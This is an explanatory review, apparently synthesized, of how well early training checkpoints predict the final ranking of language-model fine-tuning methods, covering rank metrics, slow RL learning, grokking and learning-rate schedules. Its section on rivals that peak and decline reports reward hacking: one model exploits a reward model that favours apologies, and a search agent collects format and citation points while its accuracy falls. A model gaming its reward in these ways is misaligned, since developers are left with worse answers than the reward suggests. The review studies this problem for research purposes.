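# How reliably early checkpoints rank fine-tuning methods that improve late

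## What is an early ranking, and how is its reliability measured?

An early ranking is the order of several training methods by their scores at a point well before the planned end of training. Researchers use it to forecast the final ranking, which is the order of the same methods at the planned end. The forecast can fail when score curves cross. In a hypothetical example, two methods are used to teach a language model to solve mathematics problems, both starting from a model that solves 20% of them. After 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), the first method reaches 35% and the second 30%. Both reach about 43% at 3,500 GPU-hours, but by 16,000 the first has reached only 48% and the second 60%. A team that dropped the lower scorer at 1,000 GPU-hours would have kept the worse method. The second method is called late-improving because it gains much of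 its score after the point of comparison.

Statisticians have studied such crossings since the 1970s, sometimes under the name "scissor effect". In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the evidence for conventional classifiers, using curves that plot performance against the amount of training data. The curves for logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets in one comparison, and those for naive Bayes and logistic regression crossed on 7 of 15 in another. Other researchers have reported that curves do not cross, though at least one such claim may rest on datasets too small to reach the crossing point. These counts show that crossings can be common, but they don't estimate how often fine-tuning methods for language models cross, because the learners are far simpler and the curves track data instead of training time. Viering and Loog also warn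 against summarizing a curve with one number, such as average performance over all sample sizes, because two curves that cross can then look alike.

### Methods, checkpoints and seeds

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning is any training after that. Both happen in steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) using one batch of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

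Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually follows SFT and trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. A setting called β controls the trade-off between fitting the pairs and staying close to the reference model.

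In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the mathematics experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Training used each answer's reward minus the mean reward of the 16, so it reinforced answers that scored above that mean.

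Safety training can use any of these techniques to shape how a model behaves, for example to make it refuse a dangerous request but still answer a harmless one that resembles it. If early checkpoints misrank two techniques, a developer who relies on that ranking will choose the weaker safeguard.

In this literature, different "methods" can be different algorithms or the same algorithm with a different learning rate or β. Researchers usually call the latter configurations. Much of the evidence on early rankings comes from comparing configurations, and it may not apply to comparisons between algorithms such as DPO and RL.

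A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some point in training. Researchers score a series of checkpoints to obtain the curve of scores over the course of training. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different scores, and the spread between those scores indicates how much of a difference between methods could be due to chance.

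### Why researchers compare early

The main reason is money. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied two DPO settings across grids of configurations on five sizes of the Qwen3 model, repeated part of the grid with other preference data, and added three Llama models. Training took about 8,454 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s and evaluation another 3,395, for a total of 11,849, excluding the SFT runs and failed jobs. At the largest size, 14 billion parameters, the 17 configurations took 2,809 GPU-hours to train, or roughly 165 each. Every configuration had a single seed. Using three seeds for each would have increased the total training time to about 25,000 GPU-hours.

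RL takes more compute. The study by Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours. They first compared design choices at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some variants became unstable beyond that point, then ran the more promising combinations to 16,000 and one recipe to 100,000. Few groups have enough compute to run every candidate to the end at that scale. The usual way to save compute is to stop a candidate once it no longer looks competitive with the best one known, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022) call early discarding in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*. Successive halving, for instance, does this at several points in training.

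### What "early" can mean

In the DPO study, "early" meant a checkpoint inside a full run. Mahadik and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in runs of about 2,031 steps and compared the ranking at each with the final ranking. At step 600, the correlation between the two was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. An early score requires no extra training if the run continues anyway. However, the learning rate schedule is set for the full run, and most of the decay is still to come at step 600. The checkpoint therefore differs from what the method would have produced in a run designed to get the best result in 600 steps.

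Researchers can answer that other question with a separate short run, which completes its own schedule and often uses a smaller dataset or model. In pretraining, for example, *DataDecide* (2025) used small models to predict which of several text collections would produce the best large model. Because the early and final scores come from different runs, any disagreement between them mixes the effect of stopping early with that of everything else that was smaller.

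Mohr and van Rijn draw a similar distinction between the iteration learning curve, which tracks a learner as it keeps training on a fixed dataset, and the observation learning curve, which tracks it as the dataset grows. Checkpoints give points on the iteration curve, while short runs on subsets of the data give points on the observation curve. When training makes only one pass through the data, as in the DPO study, the two curves are similar because a checkpoint at 30% has seen only about 30% of the examples. The main remaining difference is the learning-rate schedule. With several passes, as in the RL experiments of Khatri and colleagues, an early checkpoint may already have seen every problem once.

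"Early" can also mean after one training stage but before the next. A developer may choose among pretrained models by their scores before fine-tuning, or among SFT models by their scores before RL. The completed stage wasn't cut short, but the comparison is still early because the models will be trained further before users get them. *No Second Run* (2026) introduces the term "learning aptitude" for how efficiently a model improves as the amount of fine-tuning data grows, and reports that a model with a lower initial score but a higher aptitude can overtake one that started ahead.

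### What "final" can mean

The simplest definition of a method's final result is its score at the planned end of training. This score normally matters most to a team with a fixed budget, and everyone can agree to use it before the runs begin.

Some researchers instead credit each method with its best checkpoint, because scores vary between checkpoints. Across 75 SFT runs, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between the best and worst checkpoints of the same run. But the highest of ten noisy scores is high partly by luck. In 60 of the mathematical runs, they picked checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 validation questions, then tested the choice on separate questions. The gain over keeping the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from -0.33 to +0.35. Choosing by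 validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

These runs used small datasets, mostly in mathematics, and Chang and colleagues treat the intervals that include zero as inconclusive. Still, the result is a reason for caution about ranking methods by their best checkpoint. Such a ranking favours methods whose scores fluctuate more between checkpoints and methods whose runs have more checkpoints to choose from (10, 11 or 31 in this study).

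The most demanding meaning of "final" is the ceiling, the score that a method's curve approaches with unlimited training. Mohr and van Rijn call it the limit performance. For RL, Khatri and colleagues estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the score after compute C, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the method has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The two invented methods at the beginning follow this formula with R₀ = 0.20 and B = 1. One has A = 0.50 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has A = 0.70 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours.

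A method can therefore be ahead because it will end higher or because it improves faster. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also draws this distinction from the formula. Khatri and colleagues found examples of both. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. They also compared two ways to organise the generation of answers and the training on them, and found that one was much more efficient although the ceilings were similar. The more efficient one would clearly rank first at most practical budgets, but the two would nearly tie in a ranking by ceiling.

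Researchers rarely observe a method's ceiling. In the invented example, the better method is still ten points below its ceiling at 16,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only in a late phase, far beyond the reach of most RL runs with limited compute. A "final ranking by ceiling" is therefore usually a ranking of extrapolations. Because these extrapolations are based partly on the same measurements as the early ranking, the two rankings may agree partly because they share data.

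### Equal steps, equal compute, equal fractions

To compare methods at the same point, one has to decide what "the same point" is. The choice can change the order.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, whose number depends on the rank. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes supervised experiments in which high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar curves when plotted against training steps. But each LoRA step takes less compute. According to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing those experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute, so at equal compute it has taken about one and a half times as many steps. If full fine-tuning were slightly ahead at every step, comparing the runs at equal steps would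 rank it first, but comparing the same runs at equal compute could well rank LoRA first.

In the same experiments, the curves for different ranks are so similar at the beginning of training that the experimenters worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank. Low-rank versions fall behind only later, when the added weights run out of capacity. A comparison of either kind before that point shows a practical tie between versions that may be clearly ordered by the end of training.

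The DPO runs of Mahadik and colleagues lasted about 2,031 steps on one preference dataset and 469 on another, so step 200 is about a tenth of the way through the first run and more than two fifths of the way through the second. Matching by fraction of training instead puts the runs at the same point in their learning-rate schedules, but one method may then have seen four times as many examples as the other. Matching by compute is usually fairest for a developer short of money. Matching by steps or examples may be more informative for learning how a method works.

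### Measuring the agreement

Suppose there are n methods, each with an early rank and a final rank, and no ties. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, starts from the difference d between the two ranks of each method:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when the two rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because it squares the differences in rank, one method that moves five places lowers it as much as 25 methods that each move one place.

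Kendall's rank correlation, τ, looks at pairs. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let P be the number that stand in the same order early and finally, and Q the number that have swapped:

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The pairwise error rate is the number of swapped pairs, Q, divided by the total number of pairs, so τ is 1 minus twice the error rate. Coin-tossing would give an error rate of 50%, which makes τ zero. *DataDecide* uses "decision accuracy", the percentage of pairs in which the small experiment ranks the true winner higher, which equals 100% minus the error rate.

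Neither correlation gives the top of the table any special weight. Top-k retention does: it is the share of the k best methods at the end that were also among the k best early on,

retention = |early top k ∩ final top k| / k

with k set to the number of methods that a team can afford to keep. Regret goes further and counts the damage in points. It is the final score of the best method minus the final score of the method that the early ranking favoured. Mahadik and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best and the worst final scores, so that 0 is the best choice and 1 the worst. Normalising in this way permits comparison across tests with different scales, at the price that one hopeless candidate can make every other mistake look small. A loss of 2 points is a regret of 0.2 if the candidates span 10 points and 0.05 if they span 40.

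All of these measures treat the final ranking as correct, but it is also an estimate. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026), which ranks fine-tuned variants of one model on shortened tests, draws conclusions from a set of variants only if its ranking on the full test is stable. Rankings recomputed on randomly redrawn test items must correlate at 0.90 or more. Two sets failed to meet this threshold, one of late checkpoints from a run that had already converged and one of closely spaced checkpoints from a single run. When candidates are that close, a low correlation between early and final ranks may reflect only noise.

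### Ten methods, one late winner

In an example with ten methods, the one ranked sixth early in training finishes first. The five that were above it each drop one place, and the last four keep their ranks.

The method ranked sixth early on finishes first. Its move of five places adds 25 to the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²), and the five methods it passes add 1 each, for a total of 30. Spearman's correlation is therefore 1 − 180/990 = 0.82. Five of the 45 pairs have swapped order, so Kendall's correlation is 35/45 = 0.78 and the pairwise error rate is 11%. Most readers would consider these good results, even though a team that kept only the early top five would have discarded the winner.

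In a different case with the same ten methods, the method ranked fifth early ends last, and the five below it each move up one. The correlations are exactly the same as before.

| Measure | Sixth ends first | Fifth ends last |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Pairwise error rate | 11% | 11% |
| Top-five retention | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final winner among the early top five? | No | Yes |
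| Regret from choosing the early leader | Gap between first and second | 0 |

Top-five retention is also the same in these cases, since each loses one of the final top five. They differ only in whether the winner is kept and in the regret, whose size depends on the scores and not just the ranks. A half-point regret is trivial, but in the pair of curves at the beginning, the late winner finishes twelve points ahead, so choosing the early leader gives up 12 of the 40 points that the better method would have added to the starting model's score.

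The correlation can be even higher when more methods are compared. If the method ranked 51st of 100 early on finishes first and the rest keep their order, Spearman's correlation is 0.98, but a team that kept only the top half of the early ranking would have discarded the best method. A high correlation therefore shows that most methods kept roughly their places, but not that late-improving methods are safe from misranking.

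*Super Apriel* (2026) reports measurements of a milder version of the pattern, although it ranks layouts within one network, not fine-tuning methods. Each of the network's 48 layers can run one of four interchangeable components, and a layout picks one per layer. The developers scored 1,000 random layouts at successive checkpoints. At both model sizes, 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, Spearman's correlation with the final ranking exceeded 0.98 from the earliest checkpoint measured. Agreement was weaker among the layouts that ended highest. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among multiple rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 1 for all layouts, but for the top 5% it was 0.77 in the smaller model and 0.88 in the larger. Among the larger model's best layouts with medium compute requirements, ranks at step 24,000 of 34,000 still correlated poorly with the final ones.

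Part of that decline is expected, because the best layouts have similar scores and small fluctuations can reorder them. The developers also found that layouts chosen early stayed fairly close to the best available, which suggests that the regret was modest. A method that improves late can instead leave the correlation high, because only that method has moved in the ranking, while making the regret as large as its final lead.

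## Why do some fine-tuning methods improve late?

Some methods start slowly because the model rarely succeeds at the task, so training has few successes to reinforce. Others change the model only slightly at each step. Some networks fit their training data long before they do well on new data. A method can also rise in the ranking without improving any faster, when other methods peak and then get worse.

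### Rare successes in reinforcement learning

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) worked out how infrequent success slows RL in very small policies. A policy is the rule a model uses to pick its answers.

The simplest policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Plain policy gradient, the most basic form of RL, responds to each success by raising θ in proportion to 1 − p. Only a fraction p of the answers succeed, so the average change is

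dθ/dt = k p(1 − p)

where t is training time and k sets the overall speed. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is the slope of the formula for p. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = k p²(1 − p)²

Learning is about 640 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ gives the time needed to reach p = 0.5, in units of 1/k:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

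Reaching a 50% success rate takes about 108 units of time from a start of 1% and 13 from a start of 10%. Nearly half of the 108 units pass before the success rate reaches 2%. A team that stopped the run there would see a gain of one percentage point and no sign that the remaining climb to 50% would take only slightly longer.

Supervised training on correct answers is less sensitive to the starting point because the model doesn't have to find the answers itself. As Schaul and colleagues point out, its gradient contains 1 − p where the RL gradient contains p(1 − p). Many current RL methods lie in between. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several answers to the same problem and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group, which enlarges the update from a rare success. With very large groups, the same calculation gives these times to reach 50%:

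| Training rule | dp/dt | From 1% | From 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | k p²(1 − p)² | 108 | 13 | 8.1 |
| Rewards divided by their standard deviation | k (p(1 − p))^1.5 | 20 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Supervised training on correct answers | k p(1 − p)² | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The value of k differs between methods, so only the ratios are comparable across rows.

This toy model has one parameter, one task and two outcomes, and it uses average updates instead of real samples. Real groups are small, and the model being trained learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. If each answer succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K answers is 1 − (1 − p)^K, a formula that *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses to argue for giving the model hints. With 16 answers per problem, 85% of groups contain no success at p = 0.01, compared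 with 19% at p = 0.10.

In real training, unlike in the toy model, learning may never take off. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds a fallback answer as a third outcome, alongside success and error. If the success rate starts low, standard policy gradient can get trapped near a policy that always errs or always falls back. Schaul and colleagues found that when several tasks share parameters, progress on one can hold back the others, so the total score rises in stages with flat stretches between them. A curve that has flattened after an early gain may therefore rise again.

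Measured reward curves fit the model at both extremes of difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter language models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They ran the same RL method on four ranges of difficulty. Reward rose on problems with 9 to 12 and 11 to 14 operations, at the edge of the language model's ability. It stagnated on problems with 7 to 10, which pretraining already covered, and on those with 17 to 20, where the language model almost always failed. These runs compare difficulty levels, not methods, and do not show whether longer training would have raised reward on the hardest problems.

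*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared training recipes on one task. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was given programming puzzles in a newly invented language. A solution counted only if it passed every test case, and the starting model solved no puzzle even with 128 attempts at each. RL with this all-or-nothing reward stagnated. Partial credit for each test passed helped for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of solutions fully correct. The recipe that worked began with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then climbed to nearly 100%. A comparison 400 steps after the switch would therefore have shown all three recipes with success rates near zero.

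The choice of easier problems can matter as much as the reward. Sun and colleagues also tried two training sequences that led to the same target puzzles through intermediate puzzles of similar difficulty. Training ended in near-complete mastery when the intermediate puzzles were pattern-matching ones, which resemble the target, but the success rate stayed low when they were about numerical values. A theoretical analysis, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), predicts a long plateau followed by a rapid rise when adjacent difficulty levels are far apart.

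RL does not always improve performance late, though. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Error rates fell steadily, roughly along a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, with no long plateau. They drew the training problems from a collection filtered by difficulty and presented them from easy to hard. This probably kept success rates away from zero, where the toy model predicts the longest delays.

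### Cautious updates

A method can also be slow by design, because it uses a smaller learning rate or a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. This penalty, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from the reference model's. When RL uses a reward model trained on human preferences, the penalty also keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

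If λ is the strength of the pull and r is the reward for an answer, complete optimisation multiplies the answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this formula to show how a rare bad answer can become dominant when the reward model scores it too highly. For example, a bad answer that starts at 2% and scores 0.4 more than every other answer ends at 5% if λ is 0.4, at 53% if λ is 0.1 and at 98% if λ is 0.05. Weakening the pull therefore raises the average reward but makes the bad answer more likely.

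The formula describes the result of training but not its speed, so it can't predict when a method with a stronger pull would overtake one with a weaker pull. A very strong pull also blocks useful changes, so the method improves slowly and still ends up worse.

There is little evidence from actual fine-tuning curves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which held-out accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. Over the same steps, the KL divergence rose from about 0.001 to 0.007, and the reward also rose. This fits the idea that moving away from the reference model does damage, but it is a single run with 84 test questions, and the distance grew along with training time. Showing that more cautious training helps would take runs that differ only in the learning rate or in how strongly the model is pulled toward the reference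 model, followed to the end.

Small networks trained from scratch give clearer evidence that a low learning rate causes delay. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. In one version, networks with a learning rate of 0.01 needed about 10,100 steps on average to reach 95% accuracy on new sums. At 0.003 they needed 27,500, and at 0.001 only one of five reached that accuracy within 100,000 steps. Nothing in these results suggests that the slower networks avoided later damage. Each run used a fixed learning rate, so the results don't include the separate delays that learning-rate decay causes.

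### Delayed generalisation

Mehendale and Chopra studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Researchers first observed it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, according to *ILDR* (2026). In Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformer, every run fitted the training examples within 250 steps. Accuracy on new examples took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95%, depending on the run, though the runs differed only in their seeds. With that much variation, comparing two methods at step 10,000 with one run each could easily put them in the wrong order.

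Training settings also affect late improvement. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With weight decay set at 1.0 in the main experiment, 29 of 30 runs generalised within 25,000 steps, but none of the six runs at 0.1 or 0.3 did. A ranking by training accuracy would have shown no difference between these settings.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) summarises one account of the delay, in which the network first fits the data without changing its internal features much, then slowly reorganises them into a solution that works on new data. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay in ridge regression, a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, removed it in small networks by starting from input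 representations that a weaker model had learned. Fine-tuning also starts from learned representations, so this kind of delay may be less likely there.

Outside modular arithmetic, researchers have reported grokking on parity problems and on variants of image classification. For language models, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, observed delayed generalisation on five grammatical phenomena during pretraining. This is an analogue of grokking because a model in pretraining sees most texts only about once and never trains on the test task itself. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that the definition of grokking has to change for this reason. Neither paper compares fine-tuning methods.

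Sun and colleagues also call the sudden rise in their RL runs grokking. But the score on the training puzzles stayed near zero until that rise, so the model was late in learning the task itself, not in generalising from it. For SFT and DPO, the case for grokking rests mostly on analogy. Mehendale and Chopra's transformer used its whole training set at every step, so it went through the set thousands of times before generalising, whereas fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes.

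### Rivals that peak and decline

A steady method can finish ahead because the others get worse. In RL, this often happens when the reward imperfectly measures what developers want. Reward and quality rise together at first, but later the model learns to earn reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. Experiments on it usually need a second, more trusted score that training never uses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a held-out reward model provides that score.

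Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, provide the most useful recent evidence because they tracked variants of one RL method after their performance peaked. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it judged satisfied. Every 20 steps, a stronger language model graded answers to separate test questions. In the dropout variants, training ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones.

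The table shows the stronger grader's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "peak" is the best score at any point in the run.

| Model size and subject | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, peak | 30% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

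In the first and last rows, the run without dropout has a slightly higher peak and a lower late score. Dropout did not make these models learn faster. With the larger model on science, all the runs peaked near step 200. By step 600, the run without dropout had fallen to about 46%, while the dropout runs ended near 53%. The training reward was not useful for detecting late declines. For the smaller science model, it averaged 96.2% without dropout and 96.7% with it over the late steps.

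Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, and their trusted grader is a language model. On the science questions, every late answer from the model without dropout hit the length limit, so truncation may explain some of its decline. Still, the advantage of dropout persisted when they extended the 8-billion-parameter runs with and without 50% dropout to two full passes through the data.

A model can earn more reward without giving better answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, which the fine-tuned model exploited until training collapsed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent earned separate points for searching often, citing sources and using the right format. By step 1,000 its reward had risen, but the share of test answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

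*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation recurs across alignment methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it. Quality doesn't always rise and then fall under an imperfect reward, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it can also improve throughout or decline from the start. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer is harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

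Repeating the same training problems can make performance decline even when the reward is accurate. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to the final result, but at 100 the model overfitted. A method that reuses a small dataset heavily could therefore lose an early lead.

### Signs of slow improvement

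The strongest evidence is about methods that will probably never improve. If the model never samples a correct answer and the reward gives no partial credit, it has nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a graph-search task, including rewards for intermediate progress and incentives for diverse answers. All of them failed when the starting model never succeeded. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually worked, without any change to the RL algorithm. However, a short test can make a problem look impossible when the model would occasionally solve it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all of 128 attempts about 88% of the time.

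When successes are rare, the share of problems with at least one correct answer is more informative than the average score. If the success rate on every problem rises from 1% to 2%, the average rises by one percentage point, but with 16 answers per problem, the share with at least one success rises from 15% to 28%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks this share throughout training to compare how much usable signal different RL methods generate. Whether a rising share predicts rapid improvement later remains unproven.

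Rising partial credit is also unproven as a sign of later success, although it can reveal progress that all-or-nothing scores hide. It rose early on the puzzles that Sun and colleagues' model eventually mastered, but also on a harder set, where it soon levelled off and the model never produced a complete solution.

Researchers have looked for signs of grokking inside the network, and in modular arithmetic some internal measures change before accuracy on new data does. Mehendale and Chopra tested one of these, a measure of how periodic the network's internal units are, and found that it also rose in every network that never generalised. The complexity of the weights dropped too late to be a useful sign. In the transformer, it fell most steeply about 900 steps after accuracy rose.

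An early rise in accuracy also needs checking, because a model can gain points by learning how to present its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short RL training on one set of mathematics problems raised accuracy on another set by 13 points under strict marking, which required the expected answer format, but by only 3 points under lenient marking. A method that leads early for this reason may have little more to gain once models trained with other methods learn the format too.

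## How does the learning-rate schedule distort early comparisons?

Most training runs keep the learning rate high for much of the run and lower it towards the end, which is called learning-rate decay. Under a cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually throughout training. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule raises the rate briefly at the start, holds it constant, and lowers it only near the end, for example over the last 20% of steps. A checkpoint saved before the decay usually scores worse than a run of the same length that includes the decay.

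Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep overshooting and fluctuate around a point with lower loss. Lowering the learning rate reduces this fluctuation, so the loss can fall sharply during decay even if the model learns little that is new.

Suppose the weights of method X fluctuate around a point with a loss of 2.00 (lower is better), and the fluctuation adds 0.20 to the loss. Method Y's weights fluctuate around a point with a loss of 2.10, and the fluctuation adds 0.05. Before the learning rate decays, Y leads with 2.15 against 2.20. Decay removes the fluctuation, and X then leads with 2.00 against 2.10. The order flips because fluctuation adds 0.15 more to X's loss than to Y's, which is larger than X's underlying advantage of 0.10. If fluctuation had added 0.20 to both losses, checkpoints before decay would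 have understated both methods' performance but still ranked them correctly.

Decay can therefore cause misranking mainly when the candidates fluctuate by different amounts, as they may if they use different learning rates, batch sizes or optimizers. This problem doesn't arise if every candidate keeps a constant learning rate to the end, because the final scores then include the fluctuation too.

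### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed the fluctuation in a simplified model of training. In each direction that the weights can move, the loss is a bowl, ½hθ², where θ is the distance from the best point and h is the curvature of the bowl. At every step, noise with variance σ² shifts the apparent bottom of the bowl. With a constant learning rate α and no momentum (a running memory of earlier updates), their equations imply that fluctuation eventually adds this much to the loss:

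αh²σ² / (2(2 − αh))

When αh is small, halving the learning rate roughly halves this amount. Larger batches also reduce it by lowering σ². But each step multiplies the average distance from the best point by 1 − αh, so a low learning rate makes progress very slow in flat directions, where h is small.

A small example shows the trade-off. There is one steep direction (h = 1) and one flat direction (h = 0.01), and σ² = 1/h, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Training starts with an excess loss of 0.20, all of it from the flat direction. After 100 steps, the excess loss at two learning rates is:

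| Learning rate | Left in the flat direction | Fluctuation | Total at step 100 | Total without fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

A team comparing the two rates at step 100 would choose the lower one, although the higher one has made far more lasting progress. Short trials favour settings that reduce the loss quickly over settings that end with a lower loss, which Wu and colleagues call short-horizon bias.

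The bias was large in the experimenters' own version of the problem, which had 1,000 directions. A greedy schedule, which picked the learning rate and momentum that minimised the loss at the next step, ended with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings ended at 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss after 250 steps ended at 4.25. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for the first 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate. When the experimenters removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. Greedy choices were also optimal with noise if every direction had the same curvature, so the bias occurs only with both noise and uneven curvature, which are normally present when training a neural network.

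They found the same pattern in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They fitted the initial learning rate and the speed of its decay to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then trained with each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule fitted to 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000 steps. The error rates differed less, but the network with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

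These experiments compare settings of one method on small problems, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about language models. They also show that unfinished schedules are not the only difficulty. Each schedule for the digits was the best one found for its own horizon, but the short-horizon ones still did badly when the run continued.

### Unfinished schedules in pretraining

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse language-model checkpoints perform when they come from an unfinished schedule. They pretrained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with complete schedules, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They then gave each model one pass of SFT on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.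 "Any of 16" is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct.

| Pretraining | General language tasks | Level 1, single answer | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, single answer | Level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
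| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

After pretraining, the checkpoints trail the complete runs by less than 0.4 points on general language tasks. After SFT, the gap on MATH is 2.5 to 8.6 points in the "any of 16" columns. The 40-billion-token checkpoint also scores lower on every MATH measure than the complete run on 20 billion tokens. Someone who compared those two models might conclude that the extra text hurt performance, but the two complete runs score nearly the same.

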